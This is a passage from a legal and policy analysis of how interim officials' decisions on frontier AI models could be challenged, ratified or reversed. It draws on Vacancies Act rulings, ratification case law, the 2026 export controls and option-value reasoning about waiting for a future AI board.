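| Alina Habba, New Jersey | Third Circuit, December 2025 | The court disqualified Habba, but the indictments remained |
| Sigal Chattah, Nevada | Ninth Circuit, August 2026 | The court disqualified Chattah from supervising the cases, but the indictments remained |
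| John Sarcone, Northern New York | Second Circuit, August 2026 | The court upheld a ruling that invalidated his subpoenas to James's office and removed him from the investigation |

According to Scannell in *Trump US attorney pick can no longer investigate one of the president's*, the main reason for the difference is that Halligan and Sarcone had acted alone, whereas lawfully serving assistant prosecutors had worked on the New Jersey and Nevada cases. Those cases could continue once the court removed the official in charge.

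Halligan had been a White House aide with no experience as a prosecutor. According to the trial court's order in *United States of America v. James B. Comey, Jr* (2025), she obtained the indictment of Comey, a former FBI director, within days of her appointment. Two weeks later, according to the order in *United States of America v. Letitia A. James* (2025), she secured charges against James, New York's attorney general. She alone presented each case to the grand jury.

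The Attorney General may appoint an interim US attorney for 120 days, after which the district's judges may choose one. Judge Cameron Currie held that an earlier appointee had used up the 120 days before Halligan was appointed. She therefore ruled that everything resulting from Halligan's appointment, including the indictments, "must be set aside" (quoted by CBS News).

*Bondi Seeks to Revive Criminal Indictments of Comey, James* (Burnson, 2026) reports that the government's appeal called the problem at most a "paperwork mistake" that had harmed neither defendant. The government also argued that the Attorney General had cured the mistake by adopting the indictments afterwards. The claim of no harm is hard to accept in Comey's case, because the five-year deadline for charging him over his September 2020 testimony passed days after the indictment. Without Halligan's appointment, he might never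 have been charged over that testimony.

The Fourth Circuit heard the appeal on 15 September 2026. Law360's *4th Circ. Appears Split On Reviving Comey, James Indictments* reports that two of the three judges seemed to agree that the improper appointment doomed the cases. No decision had been reported by early December.

The disputes over Habba, Chattah and Sarcone mainly concerned the Vacancies Act. After their interim appointments ended, the Attorney General made each first assistant to the vacant post and also delegated the US attorney's powers to them. The government argued that they could run their offices either as acting US attorneys or under the delegation.

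The Act's text gives some support to both sides on the first argument. In its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the Supreme Court to hear the Chattah case, the Justice Department stresses that the Act refers to the first assistant "to the office", not to the departing officer's own assistant. Long practice also supports the department, which counts at least 31 occasions since the George W. Bush administration when one of its acting officials had become first assistant after the vacancy arose. GAO endorsed the practice in 2001.

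The Ninth Circuit replied that the first assistant takes over automatically, which can only happen when the vacancy begins. If an agency could name a new first assistant at any time, it would rarely need the Act's other two options, which are limited to Senate-confirmed officials and experienced senior employees. In *Office of the New York State Attorney General v. United States* (2026), the Second Circuit likewise held that Sarcone had not validly served, and the majority said the government's reading "rewards evasion and penalizes compliance".

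The courts' reading is also awkward because, as the Justice Department points out, a president could still install almost anyone as first assistant a minute before firing the US attorney. The rule would mainly constrain a new president whose predecessor's appointees had already left.

The argument about delegation matters more for a future AI regulator inside the Commerce Department. All three appeals courts held that an agency head can't hand every power of a vacant post to one person, because the Vacancies Act is the exclusive way to authorize an acting official. Doing so is unlawful even if each individual task is delegable, so a court need not settle the argument over the penalty clause. The Federal Circuit's patent ruling supports the opposite view, which gives the Supreme Court a reason to take up the question.

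It is unclear how much an agency head may delegate. The Ninth Circuit left open whether a more limited delegation would be lawful. In New Jersey, the government divided Habba's former job among three people, and a trial judge rejected that too. In its petition, the Justice Department reasonably asks whether withholding one trivial power would make a delegation lawful.

Practical effects have been modest so far. Third Circuit judges wrote that New Jersey's citizens and prosecutors "deserve some clarity and stability", and the district's chief judge eventually named a US attorney in consultation with the Justice Department. But Chattah and Sarcone were still leading their offices as first assistants after their rulings in August 2026. The Ninth Circuit had put its decision on hold while the government sought Supreme Court review. The Supreme Court's docket for *United States, Petitioner v.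 Devonte Devon Jackson, et al* (2026) listed the petition for the justices' private conference on 4 December.

If the Supreme Court takes the case and sides with the government, a Commerce Secretary could give an unconfirmed official nearly all the powers of a vacant AI post, with no time limit. If it sides with the appeals courts, the Secretary would have to keep some of those powers, find a legally valid acting official or wait for the Senate to confirm someone.

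### Who challenged, and how soon

Most successful challengers were people the government was acting against at the time, such as a convicted serviceman, an employer facing an order or a defendant awaiting trial. They also usually objected while their own cases were open. In *L.M.-M.*, people who had suffered the same treatment but had not sued got no relief.

The number of people who have relied on a decision seems to affect the remedy more than it affects whether a court finds the decision unlawful. The Supreme Court ruled against the two-member labor board even though the board had issued almost 600 decisions, but most of those cases had closed and stayed closed. Canceling everything the Federal Election Commission had done would have been much more disruptive than giving Ryder another hearing. The five offices in the Ninth Circuit with leaders like Chattah had more than 8,000 pending cases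 between them, according to 2020 Justice Department figures, and disqualifying their leaders is much less disruptive than dismissing the cases.

There are exceptions, such as the Shelby County bondholders, who got nothing despite years of reliance. The cases discussed here are also leading cases, not a representative sample. Many people with a good objection can't afford to sue or never learn of the defect, so we can't tell from these cases how often interim decisions survive.

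For AI, the pattern makes a wrong restriction easier to undo than a wrong approval. If an improperly appointed official blocks a model, its developer will know at once, has a lot of money at stake and can sue before anyone else comes to depend on the decision. Someone harmed by a wrongly approved model may discover the problem months later, when thousands of businesses are using it. By then a court would be more reluctant to cancel the approval, and canceling it might do little good if copies of the model had already spread.

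### Keeping an unlawful decision in force

European and English courts have clearer powers to rule separately on whether a decision was unlawful and when it should end. Under Article 264 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU's courts declare an unlawful act void but can state which of its effects will remain.

The Court of Justice used this power in *Kadi* (2008), after finding that the EU had frozen a Saudi businessman's assets without giving him a fair chance to respond. It kept the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct the procedure, since he might otherwise have moved his money. The court could do the same if the European Commission restricted a dangerous AI model without giving its developer a fair hearing. Article 264 wouldn't directly help a national AI authority, because challenges to its decisions go to national courts.

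In England and Wales, the Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 lets judges delay canceling an unlawful decision or cancel it only for the future. They must consider, among other things, the interests of people who relied on the decision and of those who would benefit if it were canceled. If a court canceled an AI license only for the future, a hospital that had used the licensed system would not have acted unlawfully. But someone the system had already harmed might find it harder to get a remedy.

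American courts have a less formal equivalent. They sometimes send a rule back to an agency for correction while leaving it in force. To decide whether to do this, they weigh how serious the defect is against the disruption that canceling the rule would cause.

### Could a court review the AI decisions of 2026?

The law on appointments barely applies to the American AI decisions of 2026. The Vacancies Act can't void anything CAISSI does, because the unit's head doesn't need Senate confirmation. CAISSI also mostly tests models and gives advice, so there is little for a court to cancel.

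That would change if Congress gave the unit's head the power to approve or block models. Under *Lucia*, someone with that much authority in a continuing post would probably be an officer of the United States. At a minimum, the Commerce Secretary would have to appoint the person. If Congress required Senate confirmation, the Vacancies Act would also apply.

Lutnick's June letter has no obvious appointment problem, because he is a confirmed secretary who signed it himself. A company that doubted whether export law covers remote access to an AI model could normally ask a judge to decide under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency actions that are arbitrary or exceed the agency's powers.

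The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 removes that route. It exempts what the Commerce Department does under the Act from the Administrative Procedure Act's sections on judicial review and on public notice and comment. A company that defied an export restriction and faced a civil fine would be entitled to a formal hearing. Few companies would do this, because a willful violation can also bring up to 20 years in prison.

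Courts can still hear claims that the department broke the Constitution, for example by punishing a company for its speech. In the 1990s, researchers challenged export controls on encryption software on free-speech grounds, and an appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. That argument would be harder to make for a hosted AI model, because customers use it without receiving its code.

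The other claim, that the department acted entirely outside its powers, rarely succeeds. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), the Commerce Department had put a Chinese textile company on a list of foreign firms subject to export restrictions over alleged forced labor. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to order the company's removal while the case continued. Ordinary review was unavailable, so the company had to show that the department had clearly violated the law, and it had not done so. If the legal basis for Lutnick's letter was at least plausible, as the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein thought, a similar challenge would probably have failed.

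The request that OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6 would be harder still to challenge. The Administrative Procedure Act covers final agency actions, generally decisions that end the agency's deliberations and have legal consequences. A request has no legal consequences if the company is free to refuse it. The President also isn't an agency under the Act, and it is disputed whether some White House offices are.

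But calling an action a request doesn't always protect it in court. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission with no power to ban books sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable. It thanked them in advance for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. A distributor stopped selling the books, and the publishers sued. The Supreme Court looked at what the commission did in practice and held that it was unconstitutional censorship.

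AI developers could point to Jeffrey Kessler's testimony, which linked the voluntary process to the threat of export controls, but they would still need to persuade a court that releasing a model is protected speech. Customers who lost access would also have to show that the government's pressure, rather than the company's own judgment, caused the delay. The plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), who objected to federal pressure on social media companies, lost because of a similar problem. OpenAI's earlier cooperation with the government would make coercion harder to prove.

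Court review can also take longer than the decision lasts. Both the export controls and the GPT-5.6 delay ended within three weeks, while the Chattah case took almost a year to get from the trial judge's ruling to the appeals court's. Courts usually dismiss a case once the dispute is over, but they make an exception for short-lived actions likely to happen to the same party again. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls, which would have helped Anthropic argue for that exception. Access returned before any judge had to rule.

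When the government told OpenAI in July that it could release GPT-5.6 widely, courts had even less to review. No law had prohibited the release, so the "green light" gave OpenAI no legal permission that a judge could revoke. Someone harmed by the model could sue OpenAI for damages, but the court would examine the company's conduct and probably not the officials' decision to clear the launch.

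## Approval after the fact

A properly appointed official or board that takes over later can sometimes make an earlier, defective decision valid by ratifying it, or adopting it as its own. Suppose Congress has created an AI board, and staff approve a model's release in March, before the board has any members. The members take office in September and vote to ratify the approval. If the ratification works, the approval counts as valid from March, and the developer never broke the law.

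The board could instead review the evidence afresh and issue its own approval. This might match the old one but would take effect only in September, so the developer would still have no valid approval for the six months in between.

The board might also say nothing and let the developer carry on. In business, silence from someone who knows the facts can count as ratification. Silence is a poor choice for a public body, because outsiders can't tell whether the members accepted the decision or never reviewed it.

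Finally, a legislature can validate past acts by passing a law. In 1906 Congress approved tariffs that the US government had collected without authority on goods entering the Philippines, and the Supreme Court upheld the law a year later in *United States v. Heinszen*. Congress can do more than a board because it can retroactively grant a power the official lacked at the time.

### What a ratifier needs

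American courts mostly borrow the rules on ratification from agency law, which governs when one person's acts bind another. The ratifier needs the power to do the act both when it takes place and when ratifying it.

The Supreme Court applied this rule in *FEC v. NRA Political Victory Fund* (1994). The Federal Election Commission (FEC) met the 90-day deadline for petitioning the Court to hear an appeal, but it needed permission from the Solicitor General, the government's lawyer in the Supreme Court. By the FEC's own account, he didn't give it until months after the deadline. By then he could no longer have filed a petition himself, so he couldn't ratify the commission's.

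The ratifier also has to know what it is adopting. If a board ratified a release without knowing that the model had failed a safety test, it would have agreed to something different from what the staff had done.

Courts have also looked for some independent thought by the official giving the later approval. In *Doolin Security Savings Bank v. Office of Thrift Supervision* (1998), the new head of a banking regulator had adopted charges that his predecessor brought against a bank. The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the charges after the agency persuaded it that he had made "a detached and considered judgment", so it didn't need to decide whether his predecessor had held the post lawfully.

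### How little judgment courts require

Courts rarely check whether that judgment was real. The Federal Election Commission sued Legi-Tech, a political data company, for copying donors' names from reports filed with the commission and selling them to at least 42 customers. During the lawsuit, an appeals court ruled in a different case that the commission's structure was unconstitutional because two officials of Congress sat on it as nonvoting members. The commission removed them, deliberated for three days and voted to continue the lawsuit.

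The trial judge thought that wasn't enough and dismissed the case. In *FEC v. Legi-Tech* (1996), the appeals court reinstated it. Most of the commissioners who had voted to sue were still on the commission, and the court found it "virtually inconceivable" that they would decide differently the second time. It said courts can't examine a commission's internal deliberations unless someone claims a member was actually biased, so it took the ratification "at face value", as the FEC recounts. Legi-Tech eventually paid a $20,000 penalty.

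The court may well have predicted the commissioners' votes correctly. But the second vote does little to protect the company if nobody expects it to differ from the first.

The court in *Andrade v. Regnery* (1987) had upheld an even quicker ratification. Three days into the job, a properly appointed official approved and carried out a program that his improperly appointed predecessor had planned extensively. He is unlikely to have had time to reconsider much of it.

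The best example of real reconsideration comes from the Copyright Royalty Board, three judges who set the fees that internet radio stations pay for music. In 2012 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. held that the judges' appointments were invalid and canceled their 2011 decision, which included a minimum fee of $500 a year for each station or channel. In *Intercollegiate Broadcasting System, Inc. v. Copyright Royalty Board*, Chief Judge Garland (2015) describes how three new judges then reviewed the whole written record, including sixty exhibits and the testimony of fifteen witnesses.

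The new judges said they would neither "rubber stamp" the old decision nor repeat the whole process. They gave the parties ten days to point to anything a written record couldn't settle, such as whether a witness had seemed honest. An association of college and school radio stations wanted new hearings but couldn't name any relevant evidence that the old judges had wrongly excluded. The new judges then set the same $500 fee.

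The association argued that the old judges' mistake still tainted the result. The court disagreed because the new judges had full power to reach a different answer. Garland distinguished *Ryder*, in which a higher military court couldn't cure the invalid appointments on a lower panel because its powers of review were narrower than the panel's. An AI board would have the same problem if it checked only whether staff had followed their procedures, when the staff had also judged whether the model was safe.

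The least demanding ruling involved Richard Cordray, the first director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. His January 2012 recess appointment was invalid, but the Senate confirmed him in July 2013. Six weeks later he signed a one-paragraph notice saying he believed his earlier actions were lawful but would ratify "any and all" of them to avoid uncertainty.

One of those actions was a lawsuit against Chance Gordon, a California lawyer who had sold mortgage help using a misleading "Notice of HUD Rights" (HUD is the federal housing department). A trial court had ordered him to pay $11.4 million. The Ninth Circuit held, by two votes to one, that Cordray's later notice approving the lawsuit cured the problem with his appointment, though it sent part of the payment order back for recalculation. Judge Owens (2016), in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Gordon*, reasoned that Congress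 had given the power to sue to the bureau itself, so the bureau had that power even while its director's appointment was invalid.

Cordray knew what he was ratifying because he had done it himself. But he approved 18 months of his own work in one sentence, which isn't a detached judgment in any ordinary sense. The majority didn't ask whether he had reconsidered any of it.

A later director ratified another of the bureau's old decisions after the Supreme Court struck down the limits on firing her. The Ninth Circuit accepted this ratification too in *CFPB v. Seila Law* (2021), because the defect concerned the director and not the legality of the bureau.

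### A ratification that failed

Attorney General Pam Bondi had less success with the indictments of James Comey and Letitia James. On 31 October 2025, she ratified interim US attorney Lindsey Halligan's actions before the grand jury. *Judge Casts Doubt On Legitimacy Of Halligan's Appointment* (Foretek, 2025) reports a judge's remark that Bondi couldn't have reviewed the full grand jury transcript in Comey's case before ratifying Halligan's actions, because the Justice Department didn't have it at the time.

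Judge Cameron Currie's ruling relied mainly on Bondi's lack of power to authorize Halligan to present the cases. In Currie's view, Bondi lacked that power because Halligan was not a government attorney at the time (Congressional Research Service, *Court Says Interim U.S. Attorney was Unlawfully Appointed*, 2025). Currie warned that otherwise the government could send "any private citizen off the street" to obtain an indictment and approve it afterwards (ABA Journal). In Comey's case, the time limit for charging him had also run out before Bondi acted.

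The government's claim that Bondi cured the mistake is reasonable in one respect, because as Attorney General she could have sought both indictments herself in the autumn of 2025. The ruling is also hard to reconcile with *Gordon*, in which the director's invalid appointment didn't take away the bureau's power to sue. The appeals court may have to decide whether it is enough that the ratifier could have done the act, or whether the ratifier must also have been able to authorize the person who did it.

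The stricter test would matter for AI. A board could have sent its own staff to test a model, but it may not have had the power to let the developer approve its own release. If it lacked that power, the board couldn't ratify the developer's decision.

### What the Vacancies Act forbids

Congress restricted ratification in the Vacancies Act, a few months after *Doolin*. Nobody may ratify an action that the Act's penalty clause makes void.

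The ban prevents an agency from readopting the old decision, but not from reaching the same result again. According to the Congressional Research Service, one court said that the Act prohibits a statement that "merely adopts an earlier action in identical form with no additional reasoning", but that an agency can sometimes reconsider the matter and reach a similar outcome. A new AI director could therefore approve a model that an improper stand-in had approved, but would need to give reasons, and the approval would not apply retroactively.

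Most courts favor the narrow reading of "function or duty", which limits the ban on ratification as well as the penalty. A later official can then ratify an improper approval if the absent officer could have delegated it. The Cato Institute wants Congress to settle the question by extending the penalty to duties "assigned" to an officer, with an exception for other officials who already shared them.

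In 2025 and 2026, two trial courts applied the Vacancies Act's penalty to acting members of the boards of the US African Development Foundation and the Inter-American Foundation. The Act doesn't allow acting members on those boards, and the courts rejected the government's argument that the penalty therefore didn't apply to them. If other courts follow these rulings and a president puts acting members on an AI board, its eventual members might be unable to ratify the acting members' decisions.

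### Is ratification a good idea?

The best argument for both ratification and the de facto officer doctrine is that people rely on official decisions they cannot check. Gordon's customers had paid for help that, according to the trial court, left them far worse off. Dismissing the case could have cost them their refunds because of a mistake made in Washington.

Ratification also lets an agency keep working. After the 1993 ruling against its structure, the FEC ratified its existing regulations, forms, advisory opinions, audits and lawsuits. Redoing each of them would have taken years, and many had nothing to do with the two nonvoting members. Even the royalty judges' review, done on paper, was slow. Their new decision on the fee for 2011 to 2015 came in April 2014, and the court upheld it only in August 2015.

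The main objection is that easy ratification rewards the people who broke the rules. If officials expect a successor to approve whatever they do, they have little reason to wait for a valid appointment. Shapiro, Knight and colleagues make a more specific version of this argument in *Brief for the Cato Institute as Amicus Curiae in Support of Petitioner*, which supported Gordon's unsuccessful request for Supreme Court review. Congress had generally withheld the consumer bureau's new powers, including those used against Gordon, until it had a director. If a director can later ratify their earlier use, that limit has much less effect.

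Shapiro and colleagues wrote as advocates, but they are persuasive on this point. The Ninth Circuit was right that Congress had given the bureau the power to sue, but the majority opinion barely dealt with this limit.

A new body also inherits its predecessors' evidence, as the royalty judges did. An AI board would probably rely on the staff who made the original approvals, and their files would contain only the tests they had thought to run. Customers would already be using the models by then, so overturning an approval would look disruptive compared with leaving it in place.

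### Do new bodies overturn what they inherit?

In all six appeals court cases from *Andrade* to *Seila Law*, the second decision-maker kept the first one's decision. These cases are weak evidence of how often new bodies reverse earlier decisions. If a new body drops a case, the defendant has nothing to appeal, so these cases probably reached the courts only because the outcome had stayed the same.

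In at least one clear case, a new decision differed from the original. After Currie dismissed the charges against James, prosecutors took the case to new grand juries in December 2025, and two declined to indict her. A grand jury is not a regulator, and the defective appointment may not explain the difference. But ratification would have preserved charges that those two grand juries refused to bring.

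No published study appears to have measured how often reconstituted agencies reverse inherited decisions. Researchers could start by counting how often the National Labor Relations Board reinstated its earlier decisions and how often it changed the result, because court rulings in 2010 and 2014 cast doubt on hundreds of them. In at least one case, a restored board reinstated an earlier two-member decision and incorporated it by reference.

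### Decisions older than the body

The usual rules of ratification make it hard for a body to approve a decision made before the body existed. Owens quotes two editions of the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American law. Under the older one, the ratifier must have been able to authorize the act when it happened. The newer one is more lenient about legal capacity at that time, but still requires that the ratifier "existed at the time of the act". A board that Congress creates in 2027 would fail both tests for a decision made in 2026.

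Company law has dealt with this problem for much longer. Promoters, the people who set up a company, often need to rent an office or buy stock before the company legally exists. In the English case *Kelner v Baxter* (1866), three promoters bought wine for a planned hotel company. Once the company existed, it tried to ratify the purchase but collapsed before paying. The court held that a company can't ratify a contract made before its creation, so the promoters had to pay for the wine themselves.

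The company can still adopt the contract, with effect from the date of adoption. In *McArthur v. Times Printing Co.* (1892), a promoter hired a man to sell advertising for a Minnesota newspaper company that did not yet exist. Once the company was formed, its officers knew about the contract and kept him at work without objecting. The court held that the company had adopted the contract by its conduct, but treated this as a new contract dating from the adoption.

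By the same logic, a new AI board could adopt an old approval from the day it votes, but couldn't make it valid for the months before. The comparison is weaker on liability, because the wine seller in *Kelner* had someone to sue, whereas an official who wrongly approves an AI model will rarely have to compensate anyone personally.

Many interim AI decisions wouldn't need ratification. If a Commerce Secretary restricts a model under a valid export law, the restriction remains valid when a new board opens. If no law gave anyone the power to impose the restriction, a board created later can't supply that power retroactively. Ratification is most useful when the law had already created a board and given it powers, but nobody had properly taken office. For decisions made before a board existed in law, Congress would have to specify in the law creating the board which ones stand.

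### Twenty approvals

Suppose a new AI board legally existed but had no members when its staff approved twenty model releases. Once appointed, the members could ratify all twenty approvals in one vote, fully review a random sample of five, or fully review the five riskiest.

For illustration, assume that three of the twenty approvals were wrong. A full review takes two weeks, catches a wrong approval 80% of the time and mistakenly overturns a sound one 10% of the time. To find the riskiest five, the board first spends half a day on each file, or two working weeks in total, and this puts two of the three wrong approvals in the group. The average results would be:

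| What the board does | Time | Wrong approvals found | Sound approvals overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratifies all twenty in one vote | Half a day | 0 | 0 |
| Reviews five at random | 10 weeks | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Reviews the five riskiest | 12 weeks | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| Reviews all twenty | 40 weeks | 2.4 | 1.7 |

An American court that followed *Gordon* might accept the half-day vote as readily as the 40-week review, even though the vote would find nothing.

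Reviewing only the riskiest five gives the best results for the time spent. Reviewing the other fifteen would take another 30 weeks and, on average, catch 0.8 more wrong approvals while overturning 1.4 sound ones. That could still be worthwhile if a wrong approval does much more harm than a wrong restriction.

The random sample has about a 50% chance of finding none of the wrong approvals, so a clean result would be weak evidence that the staff had done well. But it can turn up problems nobody expected. If the board's ranking were no better than chance, the five approvals ranked riskiest would include only 0.6 wrong ones on average, the same as the random sample, and the ranking would take two more weeks of work. The board should do the ranking itself, because staff who overlooked a danger when they approved a model will probably rank it as low-risk too. It could also invite outsiders to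 name specific evidence that the staff had missed, as the royalty judges did.

The board would still have to decide what to do with the fifteen approvals it hadn't fully reviewed. It could renew them for six months, say publicly that it had only skimmed the files, and reopen any of them if new evidence appeared. Developers could keep operating in the meantime, and the public statement would make clear that renewal was not a finding that the models were safe.

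## Which early decisions can be undone

A decision is reversible to the extent that someone can later undo its effects as well as its legal text. A new AI board can quickly end a developer's permission by refusing to renew an old approval, but it can't undo what people have already done with the model.

The June 2026 export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were completely reversible in law. After 18 days, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that they "are withdrawn" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Bove judged that the withdrawal effectively returned the market to where it had been before the government intervened.

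Customers still lost those 18 days. Legion LegalTech, which sued the government, alleged "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). No court tested that claim, and the company's lawyers had a reason to say "irreparable", because a company normally has to show irreparable harm to get an injunction.

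### Five decisions, from easiest to hardest to undo

A hosted model runs on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control, so the developer can switch it off. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model.

| Decision | How to cancel it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing a hosted model | Switch it back on | Lost work, and customers who have moved elsewhere |
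| Approving a hosted model | Switch it off | Harm already done, and businesses that depend on the model |
| Admitting selected users | Close their accounts | What they learned, and their head start over everyone else |
| Publishing a vulnerability | Take down the report | Readers who know how to exploit the flaw |
| Releasing model weights | Stop distributing them | Every copy that anyone has made |

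The second and third rows could sometimes swap places because, although a public approval reaches far more people, selected users often get a version with fewer safeguards. Someone with a few weeks' access to Mythos 5 could leave with a list of unfixed software flaws, and closing the account wouldn't erase the list.

Once a vulnerability is published, it can't be made secret again, but the flaw can often be fixed. If the flaw is a way around a hosted model's safeguards, the developer can block it for every user at once, as Anthropic largely did in June. A fix for ordinary software protects only the people who install it, and someone who wants to misuse a downloaded AI model has no reason to install one.

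No official can recall published weights. A court could order the developer and the main download sites to stop distributing them, but people who already had copies could keep them and train away the safeguards. The released model may matter less after a few years, once defenders have prepared and newer models have overtaken it. Approving a hosted model becomes about as irreversible as publishing it if thieves copy the weights.

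### What waiting is worth

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop land when nobody yet knows how much people will value it in its natural state. If a government preserves the land and later learns that few people care about it, it can still build there, but once it has built, it can't use what it learns. Keeping that choice open makes preservation more valuable, even to a government that isn't averse to risk. Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict development to some extent.

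Claude Henry developed the same idea separately that year. Environmental economists call this extra worth quasi-option value. According to the OECD, it depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. So if a new AI board will know no more than officials know today, waiting for it has no quasi-option value, though there may be other reasons to wait, such as the board's mandate. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, related the idea to later work on business investment, where a firm can gain by waiting before it commits money it can't recover.

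Suppose that releasing a model is worth 10 units to society, and that there is a 4% chance the model is dangerous. A board with a perfect test will open later, and waiting for it would lose society 3 units.

If the developer publishes the weights and the model is dangerous, the harm is 200. Releasing now is worth 10 − (4% × 200) = 2.0. If the developer waits, the board approves the model in the 96% of cases where it is safe, so waiting is worth (96% × 10) − 3 = 6.6. Waiting is much better, even though the model is very probably safe.

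If the developer hosts the model instead, it can withdraw it after a harm of only 20. Releasing now is then worth 10 − (4% × 20) = 9.2, while waiting is still worth 6.6. (This assumes that even a dangerous model delivers its full benefit before the developer withdraws it. If it delivered none, releasing now would be worth 8.8.)

A perfect test would raise the value of the decision to 9.6 in both cases if waiting for it lost nothing. That is a gain of 7.6 for published weights but only 0.4 for the hosted model, and waiting loses 3. With these figures, releasing now is the better choice as long as the harm from a dangerous model is below 85.

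Real tests make mistakes. Michael Hanemann showed in *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) that, for an all-or-nothing choice, the option value can't exceed the value of the information in the whole decision, so a poor test limits how much waiting can be worth. The table adds two imperfect tests to the example:

| | Weights published | Model hosted |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 2.0 | 9.2 |
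| Wait for a perfect test | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Wait for a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and blocks 10% of safe ones | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Wait for one expert who is right 70% of the time about either kind | 1.4 | 3.6 |

Waiting for the lone expert is worse than releasing the weights now, mainly because the expert would block 30% of safe models. If five such experts judged independently and decided by majority vote, the value of waiting would rise to 3.8, and waiting would again be better than releasing now. So whether to wait depends on how good the board will be, which nobody knows before it has members.

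Often the developer has a third choice, which is to host the model now and leave the decision about its weights to the board. This delays the benefits of open weights, such as letting outside researchers study the model closely, but it reserves the most irreversible step for the better-informed decision-maker.

The ability to switch off a hosted model helps only if someone notices the danger in time. If a model helped an attacker shut down a power grid in one afternoon, the full harm could occur before anyone switched the model off. Officials judging whether an approval can be undone should therefore ask how quickly the developer would detect misuse, as well as where the model runs.

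### How reversible decisions harden

A decision that was easy to undo in its first week may be hard to undo a year later, most obviously because people have come to rely on it. Suppose hospitals and payroll companies have built their systems around a hosted model, and withdrawing it would do 50 units of harm. An official who expected 40 units of harm from leaving it running would reasonably leave it running, but would have withdrawn it in the first week.

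Sunk investment can also make an interim rule harder to undo. A company that has hired people and built software to satisfy the rule may prefer to keep it, especially if its competitors would have to spend the same money to catch up.

Precedent and staff routines affect decisions about other models. Stix notes that governments often turn to existing institutions and legal texts when something unexpected happens, because that is quicker than developing new ones. Commerce Department lawyers who need to stop a model quickly can now copy the June letter. An interim decision can also last because nobody has a strong reason to reopen it, as with the domain-name policy of ICANN's initial board.

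### What the June controls left behind

When Lutnick withdrew the controls, Anthropic published four commitments. It would give the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and quickly share information about serious ways to bypass those safeguards. It would also provide staff and "a significant compute allocation" for joint research, and work toward a voluntary industry standard. Some of this would probably have happened anyway, because Anthropic and the government had been testing models together for nearly two years.

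The company could in principle break these promises, but the department had kept its power to restrict the models again. Withdrawing the license requirement therefore didn't remove the pressure to cooperate.

*License to Model* (2026), a commentary by the law firm HSF Kramer, reports that Anthropic also changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. The commentary presumes that the company was trying to comply with the directive. If Anthropic can now tell foreign users from American ones, a second ban on foreign access might not shut out Americans too. But officials may also be more willing to impose a ban that doesn't affect American users.

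Critics argue that the most important after-effect is a practice of asking the government first. Within days of the June letter, Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that developers now needed permission to release a frontier model. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that Anthropic and OpenAI now needed government approval for their lists of partners allowed to use restricted models. The companies had previously chosen these partners themselves. CNBC relied on two unnamed sources, and the White House called participation voluntary.

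The June controls can't be the only cause. The White House had already objected to wider Mythos access in April, and the order of 2 June proposed that officials and developers choose early users together. Not every cautious release is a sign of government pressure, either. In September, OpenAI first gave GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organizations and promised it to most paying customers within days. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI had slowed the release to add safety tests after finding that the model could reach the company's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. By making refusal look more dangerous, the controls probably strengthened a practice that had already begun.

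The law firm HSF Kramer suggests that businesses consider whether negotiating with regulators would get faster and better results than suing, as it seems to have done for Anthropic. That may be good advice for each company, but if they all follow it, courts may never rule on whether the Commerce Department can restrict models this way, and the practice could become normal without approval from a judge or Congress.

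Some effects may be outside the US government's control. Any company that moved its work elsewhere, for example, had no obligation to return in July. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), the research firm Gartner said that no government had previously blocked an AI model that customers were already using, and that it would probably happen again. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said in the same article that Chinese models would be an attractive back-up for some uses. *Fable's Return and Fallout* adds that other countries now have a strong incentive to build their own frontier models. These are predictions, and neither article measures how many customers or governments changed their plans.

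### A temporary body since 1996

Nuclear arms control has an interim body that has lasted much longer. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in September 1996. It bans nuclear test explosions and provides for an organization in Vienna to check compliance, but it takes effect only after 44 named countries ratify it. At the end of 2025, nine of those ratifications were still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia. Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023.

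In November 1996 the signatories of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty created a Preparatory Commission to set up the system for verifying compliance. The commission was still doing this work in 2026, and by then had built most of a planned network of 337 stations and laboratories for detecting the shock waves, sounds and radioactive traces of an explosion. The network detected all six nuclear tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017, and governments also use its data for tsunami warnings.

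The signatories could close the commission at any time, but they would lose a monitoring system that took decades and a great deal of money to build. Its professional staff can generally serve for only seven years, which limits how attached any individual becomes to the job, but the organization has become nearly permanent because its work is useful.

The commission has done this without the treaty's most intrusive power, because nobody can order an inspection on a country's territory until the treaty takes effect. Inspectors therefore can't visit the site of a suspicious explosion, but no country has had to admit them under a treaty that isn't yet in force.

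An AI testing unit could work similarly until a board exists, measuring what models can do and leaving the power to block them to the board. The comparison has limits, because the signatories agreed to the commission and pay for it. Its instruments can also detect a large explosion from another continent, whereas testers usually need the developer's help to examine an unreleased AI model.

### Keeping interim decisions reversible

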